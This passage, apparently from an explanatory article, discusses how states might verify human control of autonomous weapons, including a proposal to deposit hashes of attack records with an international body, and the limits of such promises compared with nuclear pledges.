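Inspectors could examine the software, but this would show a rival how the state's ships recognise targets, and therefore how to fool them. The state could also install a different version the next day. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested using records instead of inspections. Each weapon would store the video and commands for every attack. The state would compute a hash of each record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and deposit the hash with an international body. If another government later accused the state of using an unsupervised weapon, it could reveal only the record of that attack and show that it matched the hash.

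The scheme would keep most secrets safe and prevent a state from rewriting the record after an incident. It would not prove that the record was accurate when the weapon made it, or that the operator who pressed the button understood what was on the screen. A state could also refuse to open the record, although refusing would be informative. The Senate bill would require American weapons to record how they chose their targets, which would create the data such a system needs, but only for the Pentagon's own use.

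Without verification, governments are most likely to keep promises to do what they would do anyway. Leaders have little wish to let a computer start a nuclear war, so their nuclear pledges are believable even though nobody can inspect them. Still, Soviet leaders also wanted to keep control, and they built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory nuclear strike. A promise to have a person approve every shot is much harder to believe, because a navy would have to accept a disadvantage in battle and trust that its rival had accepted the same one.
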